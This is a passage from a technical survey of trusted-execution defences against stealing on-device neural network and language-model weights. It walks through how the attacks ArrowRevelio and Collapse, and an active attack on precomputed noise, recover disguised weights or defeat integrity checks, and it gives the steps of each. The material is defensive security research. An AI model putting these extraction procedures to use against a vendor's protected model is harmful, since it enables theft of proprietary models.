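TEESlice was on average 18 times as fast as running everything in the TEE, and fast enough for live video at 30 frames a second. The graphics card accounted for only 3% of the running time. The slices in the TEE took 40%, moving data in and out took 36%, and the non-linear steps in the TEE took 21%. It is hard to guess how much of the speedup would carry over to a phone, whose secure world would have to do all the work outside the graphics card with a slower processor and much less memory.

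The security claims rest on several assumptions, some safer than others. They assume that the app reveals only the model's final label, without confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps for tasks such as document scanning and face recognition, and all of them behaved this way. The claims also assume that the TEE itself is secure, so they do not cover side channels (clues such as timing that leak from a computation without anyone reading its memory).

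The one-time pads worried several of the paper's reviewers. Pads, like the random numbers in secret sharing, are safe to use only once, so TEESlice needs a constant supply of new ones, along with the backbone's precomputed output for each. TEESlice's designers reply that the vendor can send pads in batches and top them up when fewer than 5% are left. That seems workable, but a heavily used app would need to go online regularly, and the speed tests do not include this overhead. Preparing random values in advance may also tempt designers to reuse them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) is about weaknesses in language-model systems that rely on this kind of noise.

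The developer must also build the model this way from the start and find a public backbone that suits the task. This is less of a burden for language models, because many developers already customise them in a similar way with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices called adapters. Li and colleagues extend TEESlice to such models by treating the adapters as the private part. An earlier test in the audit used BART, a fairly small language model, on three text classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy against TEESlice, 56.1% with the whole model hidden and 81.5% with no protection.

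### Choosing what to shield after training

A vendor with a finished model may not want to train it again. TensorShield, from Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, goes back to cutting up a trained network, but tries to choose the pieces better. It works with tensors, blocks of weights such as the filters in one convolution layer, and gives each one a score:

$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i\right) \times \bigl(1 - \cos(A_{\text{private}}, A_{\text{public}})\bigr)$$

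The first factor estimates how much the latest training updates $\Delta w_i$ to the tensor's $n$ weights changed the model's error. Dividing by $n$ stops big tensors from scoring highly just because of their size. The second factor compares two heat maps, $A_{\text{private}}$ and $A_{\text{public}}$, which show the parts of a picture that matter at that point in the private and public models. If the maps match, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero, however important the tensor is. There is no point in protecting such a tensor, because a thief can get the same ability from the public model.

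The software then simulates the theft to find the smallest set of top-ranked weights it can shield while keeping the stolen copy's accuracy within one percentage point of the black-box result. It shields the top few tensors, builds a surrogate from the others and trains it. A full simulation takes 100 passes through the data, but the surrogate's error in the first few passes roughly predicts how well the theft will work, so the software needed only 11 passes on average.

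For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield shielded about 8% of the weights, spread across early and late layers. In the same comparison, shielding the last four layers covered more than 85% of the weights and still failed to secure the model. TensorShield uses a similar ranking to pick the activations that most need masking, so it doesn't have to mask them all.

Across four networks and four image datasets, model-stealing accuracy against TensorShield was 1.03 times the black-box baseline, and membership inference accuracy was 1.00 times the baseline. The tests ran on a HiKey 960, the type of board used to test DarkneTZ, and on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. On the HiKey, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times as fast as Occlumency, which runs the whole network in the TEE. ResNet18 took 0.12 seconds per small image instead of 0.30, and 0.86 seconds per larger image instead of 3.82. However, Sun, Jiang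 and colleagues had enlarged the board's secure memory to 64 MB, four times what Mo and colleagues had, and app developers can't enlarge the secure memory on users' phones.

On the audit's scale, 1.03 is excellent. The comparison is fair in that both teams used the same attack software and the same limit of 1% on queries. But TensorShield chooses which tensors to protect by running the audit's model-stealing attack until it no longer works, so a good score against that attack is almost guaranteed. The other 92% of ResNet18's weights remain outside the TEE, and private data shaped all of them, which Zhang and colleagues identified as the underlying fault. The exposed weights may be useless to any thief, but they have been shown to be useless only for this attack with this many queries. TEESlice has a worse score but seems to be in a stronger position, because its protection doesn't depend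 on guessing the attack correctly. Sun, Jiang and colleagues do not compare the two directly, since TEESlice needs its own training method.

TensorShield also leaves some critical tensors on the graphics chip in disguised form when that is faster. Their safety then depends on the disguise. Wang, Dong and colleagues question in *Game of Arrows* how secure such disguises are for language models.

*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar trade-off for models with adapters. Keeping every adapter in the TEE while the frozen model runs on the graphics chip is secure but slow, because adapters are scattered through the network and data has to enter and leave the TEE at each one. AegisGuard keeps the most sensitive adapters in the TEE and runs the others outside. To find the sensitive ones, it adds random noise to the adapters during training and uses reinforcement learning,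 a method of learning by trial and reward, to rank them by how much each affects model stealing. Before placing the selected adapters in the TEE, it prunes them to shrink both the adapters and the data they exchange with the graphics chip.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that a stolen copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding, so AegisGuard also matches the black-box baseline for stealing. Inference took a half to a third as long as with full shielding, and the TEE needed a quarter of the memory. But AegisGuard is faster because it moves adapters out of the TEE, and the developer trained those adapters on private data. The ranking is based only on what helps someone steal the model. An adapter could be nearly useless for that and still contain traces of the training records, so a good result on stealing doesn't show that the scheme protects against membership inference.

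## Disguising weights so that an untrusted chip can compute with them

TensorShield hands some of its critical tensors to the graphics chip in disguise, and other systems do this with every large layer. Weight obfuscation of this kind has three steps:

1. **Disguise.** The TEE changes a layer's weights $W$ with a secret transformation and releases the result, $\widetilde{W}$, to ordinary memory.
2. **Offload.** The graphics chip multiplies the layer's input $X$ by $\widetilde{W}$ and returns the answer.
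3. **Restore.** The TEE uses its secret to turn $X\widetilde{W}$ into $XW$, performs the non-linear step and moves on to the next layer.

The restoring step has to take little computation, since otherwise the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. Most of the attacks below exploit something designers did to keep that computation small.

### Why a fully random mask defeats the purpose

The safest disguise would be to add a random number to every weight. The TEE would release $W + R$, where $R$ is a table of random numbers the same size as $W$. The graphics chip would return $XW + XR$, and the TEE would subtract $XR$ to get $XW$.

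However, the TEE must first compute $XR$, and it can't do this in advance because $X$ depends on what the user typed. $R$ is exactly as big as $W$, so multiplying $X$ by $R$ takes as long as multiplying $X$ by $W$. In BERT-base, a fairly small language model, a typical layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, so either multiplication requires 589,824 individual multiplications per token. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) call this construction self-defeating for that reason in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

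Designers have therefore looked for disguises with enough structure to be easy to undo. Each column of $W$ holds the weights that produce one output number, so the TEE can multiply a column by 3 and then divide that output by 3, or shuffle the columns and then put the outputs back in order. SOTER scales the weights, as does TSQP, a system for networks whose weights are rounded to a few bits. TransLinkGuard, a system for language models, shuffles them.

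### ArrowMatch: scaling and shuffling preserve directions

A column of weights can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Scaling changes only the arrows' lengths and shuffling changes only their order, so their directions stay the same. *Game of Arrows* (2025), by Wang, Dong and colleagues, uses this in an attack called ArrowMatch. Like the attack in Zhang and colleagues' audit of partitioned networks, ArrowMatch relies on the public model that the developer fine-tuned (trained further) on private data. Fine-tuning usually moves each arrow only slightly, so the thief can match each disguised column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction.

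For example, a layer might have three columns, A, B and C, with three weights each. The TEE multiplies A by 2, B by 4 and C by 3, then releases the scaled columns in the order C, A, B.

| Column | Public weights | Private weights | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (30, 10, 10) | (31, 9, 12) | (62, 18, 24) |
| B | (−10, 20, 30) | (−12, 20, 29) | (−48, 80, 116) |
| C | (−20, −30, 10) | (−19, −29, 9) | (−57, −87, 27) |

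The thief doesn't know which released column is which, but can measure the angle between two columns by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the columns point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The released column (62, 18, 24) scores 0.998 against public column A, 0.18 against B and −0.60 against C, so it must be A. The other two are just as easy to match.

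The thief still has to find the length of each column, and does so by querying the protected model and fitting the lengths to the labelled answers. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper found this weakness in five widely used defences.

### ArrowCloak: one mask shared by every column

The same paper proposed a repair called ArrowCloak. Before shuffling, the TEE also pushes each column away from its original direction. It first builds a single mask vector by adding up the private columns $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with secret coefficients $k_j$:

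$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{n} k_j w_j$$

It then gives each column a secret scale $p_i$ and a secret amount $q_i$ of the mask:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Finally it shuffles the results. For the whole layer, with $D$ holding the scales, $q$ the mask amounts and $\Pi$ the shuffle, the released table is

$$\widetilde{W} = (WD + vq^{\top})\,\Pi$$

To restore the output, the TEE undoes the shuffle, subtracts the mask's contribution and divides by the scales:

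$$XW = X\widetilde{W}\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} - (Xv)\,q^{\top}D^{-1}$$

The TEE itself has to multiply the input $X$ only by $v$, a single column. Liu and colleagues calculate that, across the 72 large weight tables of BERT-base, the correction takes 0.20% of the arithmetic needed to run those layers inside the TEE.

In the toy layer, suppose every $k_j$ is 4. The private columns add up to (0, 0, 50), so the mask is $v$ = (0, 0, 200). It lies along the third axis only because the example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy; a real mask could point in any direction. Let the mask amounts be 9 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C.

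| Column | After scaling | Mask added | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (62, 18, 24) | 9 × 200 | (62, 18, 1824) |
| B | (−48, 80, 116) | 1 × 200 | (−48, 80, 316) |
| C | (−57, −87, 27) | 5 × 200 | (−57, −87, 1027) |

The TEE can still recover the layer's correct output. For the input (1, 1, 1), the private column A should give 31 + 9 + 12 = 52. The graphics chip computes 62 + 18 + 1824 = 1904. The TEE has the product of the input and the mask, which is 200, so it subtracts 9 × 200 from the chip's result and divides by 2 to get 52.

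ArrowMatch now fails because the released version of A scores 0.34 against public A but 0.80 against public B. All three released columns look most like B, because B points furthest along the mask.

### ArrowRevelio: finding the mask and removing it

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues published an attack on ArrowCloak called ArrowRevelio. It works because every column contains some amount of the same vector. The thief needs only the public model and the released weights, and does not need to query the protected model.

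First, the thief finds the direction of the mask, which is easy because the mask has to be large to hide the directions of the columns. In the toy layer, the first two numbers of each released column are between −87 and 80, while the third ranges from 316 to 1824, so the columns differ mostly along the third axis. For real layers, the thief subtracts the average column and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the direction in which the columns vary most. With three columns, the estimate is about 5 degrees off. With hundreds, it is nearly perfect, and the worst error in any layer of the three classifiers that Liu and colleagues checked was 0.032 degrees.

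Next, the thief projects that direction out of both the public and the released columns, deleting the part of each column that lies along the mask. In the toy layer, assuming the axis is exactly right, this means crossing out the third number. The released columns become (62, 18), (−48, 80) and (−57, −87), and the public ones become (30, 10), (−10, 20) and (−20, −30). Each correct pair now has a cosine similarity above 0.99, and every wrong pair has one below zero. In a real layer, the thief uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

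Finally, the thief estimates how much each column was scaled and how much mask it contains, by finding the values that best explain the released column in terms of its public partner. For column A the best scale is 2.04, close to the true value of 2. Subtracting the mask and dividing by the scale gives:

| Column | Private weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | (31, 9, 12) | (30.4, 8.8, 10) |
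| B | (−12, 20, 29) | (−11.5, 19.2, 30) |
| C | (−19, −29, 9) | (−19.8, −30.2, 10) |

The first two numbers are in exactly the right proportion, although their size is slightly off. For the third, the thief always has to use the public value, because the mask hides whatever fine-tuning changed along that axis. Losing one direction is serious when there are only three, but hardly matters when there are 768.

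Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, using ArrowCloak's released code to choose the secrets. They recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden correspondences between columns. The three stolen classifiers gave the same answer as their victims on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs:

| Model and task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
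| ViT-B/16, sorting pictures into 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, judging whether a text is positive | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, same task | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The output of a model that outlines polyps in medical images matched that of its copy 98.35% of the time. The results for two image generators were weaker. Their copies produced images with the same main subject but different details, such as accessories and backgrounds, perhaps because small errors build up over the many steps of generating an image.

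The tests ran on a server with an AMD EPYC 9115 processor and an Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics card, where the BERT attack took under 12 seconds. The thief can therefore copy the released weights off the phone and finish the attack on another machine.

The thief needs the right public model. When Liu and colleagues tried to match a disguised GPT-2 against a version that someone else had trained independently, they recovered only 0.09% of the correspondences. A thief can tell when the model is the wrong one, because no column has a clear best match. Their score for the clarity of the matches was 0.805 for the right model and 0.009 for the wrong one. A company that trained its model from scratch and never published an early version would be much safer from this attack.

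### More mask directions

An obvious fix is to use many shared masks instead of one. With $r$ mask directions, the thief has to remove $r$ directions and loses the private changes along all of them. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose weight columns have 768 dimensions. The table's last column gives the arithmetic the TEE does for corrections as a share of what it would do to run the same layers entirely itself.

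| Mask directions | Correspondences recovered | Agreement with victim | TEE's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions the copy is useless, because the task has only two possible answers and the copy agrees with the original model about as often as random guessing would. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic, counted in operations rather than measured time, as it would without the graphics chip. The thief can find the number of masks by counting the directions before the strength of the variation drops sharply. This gave the right number in every layer tested.

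### Why the appeal to Learning with Errors fails

ArrowCloak came with an argument that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem behind many modern encryption schemes. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of numbers $s$ and publishes many equations of the form

$$b = \langle a, s \rangle + e \pmod q$$

where $a$ is a random list, $e$ is a small random error and the arithmetic wraps round at $q$. Without the errors, anyone could solve for $s$ with school algebra. With suitably chosen errors, nobody knows an efficient method.

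The ArrowCloak argument starts from an equation that is certainly true,

$$W_{\text{pub}} = \widetilde{W}\,T + (W_{\text{pub}} - W)$$

where $W_{\text{pub}}$ is the public model and $T$ undoes the disguise. It looks like LWE if the public weights play the part of $b$, the released weights play $a$, $T$ is the secret, and the changes from fine-tuning are the errors. Liu and colleagues found three faults in this.

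A proof that ArrowCloak is hard to break must show that anybody who could break it could also solve LWE. The argument instead rewrites ArrowCloak so that it resembles LWE, which doesn't show this, because easy problems can be written in that form too.

The conversion to whole numbers is also wrong. If every number in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 is multiplied by 10 to remove the decimals, the left side becomes 5 × 4 = 20 and the right side becomes 2. The sides differ because both factors on the left are multiplied by 10, and wrapping the numbers round doesn't fix this.

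The third fault is in the randomness. LWE needs $a$ to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of it. In ArrowCloak, both the released weights and the "errors" come from the same private weights. The original paper checked whether the fine-tuning changes followed a bell curve, which does not test independence. The changes often fail even that check. All 73 protected layers of the BERT model passed, but only 1 of 48 layers in the image classifier and none in the image generators did. Passing did not stop the attack, which recovered every correspondence in BERT.

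According to Liu and colleagues, a preprint called *MOSAIC* questioned the LWE argument in July 2026 but did not present an attack that recovers weights. ArrowRevelio later established that the scheme is breakable, which doesn't follow from a failed proof alone.

### Four building blocks behind many disguises

The history so far is of one trick at a time. In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues tried to deal with a whole family at once. They showed that the weight transformations in seven published systems come from just four building blocks:

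| Building block | Disguise | How the TEE undoes it | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | $W + S$, where $S$ is nearly all zeros | Subtracts $XS$ | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask | $W + AB^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ have few columns | Subtracts $(XA)B^{\top}$ | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| Shuffle | $W\Pi$ | Reorders the outputs | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |
| Scaling | $WD$ | Divides the outputs | SOTER, TSQP, ArrowCloak |

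A low-rank mask can change every weight yet takes little computation to remove, because it is built from a few shared directions. Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced this mask in *LoRO*, which relies on it alone, after finding that earlier disguises had a statistical weakness. They reported that inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE, and that stealing accuracy was 0.94 times, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier methods.

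Combining the blocks in new ways doesn't lead anywhere new. Two shuffles in a row are just another shuffle, a low-rank mask is still low-rank after someone scales its columns, and the sum of two sparse masks is still fairly sparse. Zhou and colleagues used rules like these to prove that every efficient combination reduces to one form:

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $L$ is a low-rank mask. An attack on this form therefore threatens the whole family, including combinations that nobody has published yet.

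### Collapse, and why changing the keys can help a thief

As a precaution, several systems periodically change their secrets and release the same weights in a new disguise. An attacker using Collapse exploits this by saving each version. In the experiments, the sparse mask stayed fixed while the low-rank mask, scales and shuffle changed.

The thief first has to work out which columns in different versions correspond. Suppose each version has $r$ mask directions, and the thief takes $k$ columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same $k$ private columns, the combined $2k$ columns contain only $k + 2r$ independent directions. Each mismatched column adds one. With $k = 32$ and $r = 2$, a count of 36 independent directions means a perfect match, and 41 means that five columns are mismatched. The thief starts with random sets, swaps columns until the count reaches its minimum,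 then removes columns one at a time to find the exact pairs.

The second stage removes the low-rank masks. The thief takes two groups of columns from a pair of versions. The groups have different private columns but share the same masks, so the directions common to both are the mask directions. A second pair of versions gives another set of masks, and with all four versions the thief can recover even the parts that any one mask covers. In the toy layer, the third number of each column could not be recovered because the mask lay along that axis. A second version with its mask along the first axis would reveal the third number.

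In the last stage, the thief matches the columns to the public model, estimates their scales and looks for individual weights that are suspiciously different from the public ones. The sparse mask probably covers those weights, so the thief replaces them with public values. The thief then corrects the remaining errors by fine-tuning on labelled answers, no more than 1% as many as in the original training set.

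Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-base, an image classifier and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. They applied each system's weight transformation but did not run the complete systems.

| Disguise | Average accuracy of stolen copy |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
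| All four building blocks together | 90.0% |
| No protection | 91.1% |
| Black-box baseline | 62.5% |

A thief who only fine-tuned the disguised weights got about 40%, worse than starting from the public model. That may be why the disguises looked safe. LoRO's low stealing figure, for example, came from tests that Collapse has since made outdated.

Zhou and colleagues point out that changing keys more often can therefore make theft easier. Keeping them fixed doesn't protect ArrowCloak either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version. The main results come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide and consistent across ten combinations of model and task.

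### The proposed extension and its limits

All four building blocks leave each released column based on a single private column. Zhou and colleagues propose a fifth that mixes them. It multiplies the weights by a table

$$M = P_1D_1 + P_2D_2$$

where each $P$ is a shuffle and each $D$ a scaling, so that every released column is a weighted sum of two private ones. They choose $M$ so that its inverse is just as sparse, which keeps the restoring step cheap. A sixth block mixes the rows as well, and the TEE then has to transform the input to match. The full disguise is

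$$X \rightarrow XM_X, \qquad W \rightarrow M_X^{-1}(W + L + S)\,M_W$$

When the graphics chip multiplies the two, $M_X$ and its inverse cancel. The TEE removes $M_W$ and the masks at the end.

Against this disguise, copies stolen with Collapse averaged 62.2% accuracy, the same as the black-box baseline. A prototype took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The prototype's secure part ran in Occlum, which runs ordinary programs inside Intel's SGX, so these times are a poor guide to speed on a phone.

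Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse with the same settings as before and did not try to adapt it to the new mixing tables. They claim no formal guarantee and leave adapted attacks to future work. This limit is important because ArrowCloak also brought the previous attack down to nearly the black-box level before somebody designed an attack specifically against ArrowCloak.

The results also vary around the average. For the smaller Qwen model, the stolen copy reached 1.14 and 1.31 times the baseline on two tasks. For the picture classifier, it fell to 0.78 times the baseline. That lower figure isn't really extra security, because a thief who noticed it could ignore the disguised weights and start from the public model.

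### Noise prepared in advance

Some systems must also hide how they disguised the weights. TransLinkGuard shuffles a layer's weights, so the TEE must shuffle the layer's input in the same way. An attacker who saw the input before and after shuffling would learn the shuffle. The TEE therefore hides the input with a random mask $m$, much like TEESlice's one-time pads, and later removes the mask's effect, $mW$.

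If $m$ is new each time, calculating $mW$ takes a full multiplication, which is the same problem as with the dense random mask. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026), for each layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B, the TEE would have to load 224 MB of weights and compute for over 70 milliseconds, which adds up to more than 2 seconds per token.

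The shortcut is to prepare a few masks and their effects when the system starts, say ten of them, and to make each new mask by adding these together in random proportions:

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i n_i, \qquad mW = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i\,(n_iW)$$

This needs only 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer. Each mask combines the same ten vectors in new proportions $\alpha_i$, so all the masks lie in a space of at most ten dimensions, while the input has 14,336.

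The attack on this design is active. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can choose what goes in.

1. The attacker sends an input of all zeros. The TEE adds a mask, shuffles the result and sends it out, so the attacker sees a shuffled mask and nothing else. Eleven or twelve such requests are enough to learn all ten directions.
2. From these, the attacker builds a filter that deletes anything lying in those directions.
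3. The attacker sends an input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and filters the output. The mask disappears, and what remains identifies where the 1 went.
4. Repeating this for every position recovers the entire shuffle, and with it the layer's weights.

Recovering one layer's shuffle took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The reconstructed 8B model had an accuracy of 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE. Unlike ArrowMatch and its successors, this attack works without a public model. Using a random subset of the masks each time, or preparing more masks, slowed the attack but did not stop it.

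The speed tests ran on a server with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia A100 graphics card, and the attacks ran against simulations of the protocols. The simulated TransLinkGuard used prepared masks because the February paper argues that a large language model would be too slow without them. The first token of an answer took 187 seconds with fresh masks, compared with 3.6 seconds with prepared ones. That difference makes the argument persuasive, but the attack applies to how someone would probably have to build TransLinkGuard. TEESlice avoids the problem if the device never reuses a pad.

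The same flaw undermines integrity checks in SOTER and TSQP. To catch a graphics chip that returns false answers, the TEE hides test inputs among the real ones and compares the results with answers it already knows. SOTER makes each test by combining ten stored vectors, again for speed. An attacker can record two batches of traffic and work out which directions they share. These are the directions of the tests, because the user's data differs between the batches. The attacker can then recognise every test, answer it correctly and tamper with everything else. In the simulation, this always worked once each batch included ten tests. However, the simulation used random numbers from a bell curve as the user's data, and data from an actual model might be less regular.

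### Which newer designs have faced these attacks

Liu and colleagues attacked only ArrowCloak, and Zhou and colleagues tested only the systems in their table of results, so several other designs remain untested against ArrowRevelio and Collapse. One is GroupCover, which mixes columns in groups. Zhou and colleagues did not attack it, but they note that it groups similar columns together, so the public model may help a thief guess the groups. Another is the system in *SLIM* (2026), which Wang, Guan and colleagues present as a way to avoid choosing between slow disguises and insecure ones.

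Amulet takes a different approach to the cost of dense masks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, multiply each layer's weights by dense secret matrices on both sides:

$$\widetilde{W}_i = Q_{i-1}^{-1}\,W_i\,Q_i$$

Each layer's output already has the disguise that the next layer needs, so the disguise can stay on between layers. The TEE disguises the input at the start and restores the answer at the end. For non-linear steps, Amulet temporarily replaces the dense disguise with a shuffle and adds matrix multiplications on the graphics chip. On a laptop with SGX and an RTX 2070 Super, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model and was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. Disguising a model can make it much larger, as with ResNet-152, which grew from 223 MB to 677 MB.

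Mao and colleagues knew about ArrowMatch but report no test against it. They rely on a proof that the released weights carry no information about the private ones, along with charts showing that the two have different statistics. The proof treats layers one at a time, and the published formulas suggest that it doesn't hold for a whole language model. In an attention block, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, two weight tables $W_v$ and $W_o$ act one after the other. Amulet releases them as $N^{-1}W_vS$ and $S^{-1}W_oN$, with the same secret $N$ at both ends because of a connection that skips past the block. Anyone can multiply the two:

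$$(N^{-1}W_vS)(S^{-1}W_oN) = N^{-1}\,W_vW_o\,N$$

The result has the same eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a square matrix) as the private product $W_vW_o$. These reveal some information about the weights, though perhaps not enough to steal the model.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises image networks with a method called ConvShatter. It subtracts a secret combination of random filters from every real filter in a layer, then releases the random filters and the altered ones together, shuffled and mixed with decoys. The graphics chip does the convolutions, and the TEE reconstructs the correct output from the results. Zheng and colleagues designed the method to resist an earlier attack based on cosine similarity, and report that stealing attacks did no better than guessing. The paper seems unfinished, since its abstract gives a 16% saving in overhead followed by the words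 "replace with the concrete value or percentage".

ConvShatter's published algorithm has features that the newer attacks might exploit. It subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer, so subtracting one disguised filter from another cancels that combination. An attacker would still have to undo the shuffling. This includes a shuffle of the channels inside each filter, which neither ArrowRevelio nor Collapse was built to handle. ConvShatter also hides each layer's input with a mask, then subtracts the mask's effect, which it calculated in advance. As written, this gives the right answer only if the TEE uses the same mask every time. The phone's owner knows the picture that goes into the first layer, and could find that layer's mask by subtracting the picture from its masked version.

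## Keeping a whole language model in protected memory, and what still leaks

Partial shielding and disguised weights both leave a thief with released weights to match against a public model. Keeping every weight in protected memory removes that option and returns the thief to the black-box baseline.

TrustZone's secure world usually has far too little memory for a language model. Running a model there is also slow, because the secure world normally has to compute on the phone's ordinary processor. The phone assigns its neural processing unit (NPU) to the normal world at start-up. Two recent systems, TZ-LLM and ASGARD, give the protected side more memory and let it use the NPU.

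### TZ-LLM: secure memory that grows and shrinks

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, run an entire language model as a trusted app inside TrustZone. They first timed a straightforward version on a development board. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion 8-bit weights, took 11.6 seconds to get ready. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing a contiguous stretch of memory took up to 4.2, decrypting the weights took 0.9, and reading them from storage took most of the rest. The board's CPU then needed another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

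Permanently reserving 8 GB for the model would avoid much of the wait, but few phones can spare it. TZ-LLM instead borrows memory when a prompt arrives. It uses a feature of Linux (which Android is built on) that sets aside a stretch of physical memory and lets ordinary apps use it, as long as Linux can move their data elsewhere at any time.

1. The trusted app asks for more memory. Linux moves other apps' data out of the next block and passes on the block's address.
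2. The secure world's operating system checks that the block directly follows the memory it already has. It can't take this on trust, because an attacker may control Linux.
3. Linux reads the encrypted weights from storage straight into the block. The block is still unprotected at this point, but an attacker who looks sees only ciphertext.
4. The secure system extends its protected region over the block. The trusted app then decrypts the weights and checks that nobody has altered them.
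5. When the phone needs memory back, the secure system wipes the last block and releases it first, so the protected region stays in one piece.

A language model uses its weights in the same order every time, so these steps can overlap with the computation. While the NPU works on layer 1, the ordinary processor can decrypt layer 2 and the storage can deliver layer 3. The wait for the first token then depends on whichever resource is busiest:

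$$T_{\text{first token}} \ge \max\left(T_{\text{storage}},\; T_{\text{CPU}},\; T_{\text{compute}}\right)$$

Here $T_{\text{storage}}$ is the time to read the weights. $T_{\text{CPU}}$ is the time for all the ordinary processor's work, including moving memory, decrypting and some of the model's arithmetic. $T_{\text{compute}}$ is the time for the model's arithmetic on both chips. With a fifth of the weights already in memory, TZ-LLM came within about 10% of this limit.

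TZ-LLM gets that close with a simple rule for the ordinary processor. The processor first runs any of the model's arithmetic that is ready, even if it has to interrupt a decryption. Otherwise, it prepares whichever weights the model will need soonest. TZ-LLM can also keep the first few layers in secure memory between prompts, so the next answer starts immediately while the other layers load.

The method works less well for mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their weights for each token, but TZ-LLM can't predict which ones, so it loads them all.

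### Sharing the neural processor between two worlds

The simplest way to share the NPU would be to give each world its own complete driver, the software that operates the chip. But designers try to keep the secure world small, and Wang, Shi and colleagues estimate that the Linux driver for their board's NPU, with the parts of Linux it relies on, has more than 60,000 lines of code. Each switch between drivers would also take 32 milliseconds.

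TZ-LLM splits the driver instead. The Linux part keeps control of power, clock speed and the queue of jobs. The part in the secure world, about 1,000 lines of code, only sets up the memory for each job, starts the job and receives the signal when it finishes.

When the trusted app has work for the NPU, the secure driver puts an empty placeholder in Linux's queue. Once the placeholder reaches the front, Linux hands over the chip. The secure driver locks Linux out of the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If the driver opened the memory first, a job that an attacker had already started could copy the weights out. The driver also numbers its jobs so that Linux can't repeat or reorder them. Linux can still refuse to run a job, which leaves the user without an answer but doesn't expose the weights.

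### What TZ-LLM costs

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested their system on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip, 16 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. They used four models, from TinyLlama at 1.0 GB to Llama-3-8B at 7.9 GB, and mainly compared the system with an unprotected one that also loads the model from storage for every prompt. Across three collections of realistic prompts, protection lengthened the average wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3%. Later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

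The slowdown was worst for medium-length prompts:

| Prompt length | Extra wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 2.5–22.3% |
| 128 tokens | 22.2–55.3% |
| 512 tokens | 10.2–15.2% |

With a short prompt, the processor can move memory and decrypt while it waits for storage, and with a long one, it can do this work during the model's arithmetic. At 128 tokens, neither the storage reads nor the arithmetic take long enough to cover all of this work, so some of it adds delay.

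The comparison slightly favors TZ-LLM, because a phone with plenty of memory could keep an unprotected model loaded. Compared with a model that is already loaded, TZ-LLM's overhead was 8% to 21% on two of the collections, but 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third, which contains chats with short prompts. Keeping more layers in secure memory reduces this overhead but leaves less memory for other apps.

TZ-LLM also doesn't make the model smaller. Llama-3-8B occupies about 8.4 GB while it runs, more than the total memory of an 8 GB phone. Moving memory slows other apps too. Scores on Geekbench, a general speed test, fell by up to 6.7% while the model was loading and processing the prompt, but were almost unaffected afterwards.

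### ASGARD: a protected virtual machine

TrustZone's need for contiguous memory causes much of this trouble. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids that need by using a hypervisor, a small program that runs underneath the operating system and controls which physical memory the operating system can reach. *ASGARD* builds on pKVM, Android's protected hypervisor. Android runs on top of pKVM, and the model runs beside Android in a separate virtual machine with its own copy of Linux.

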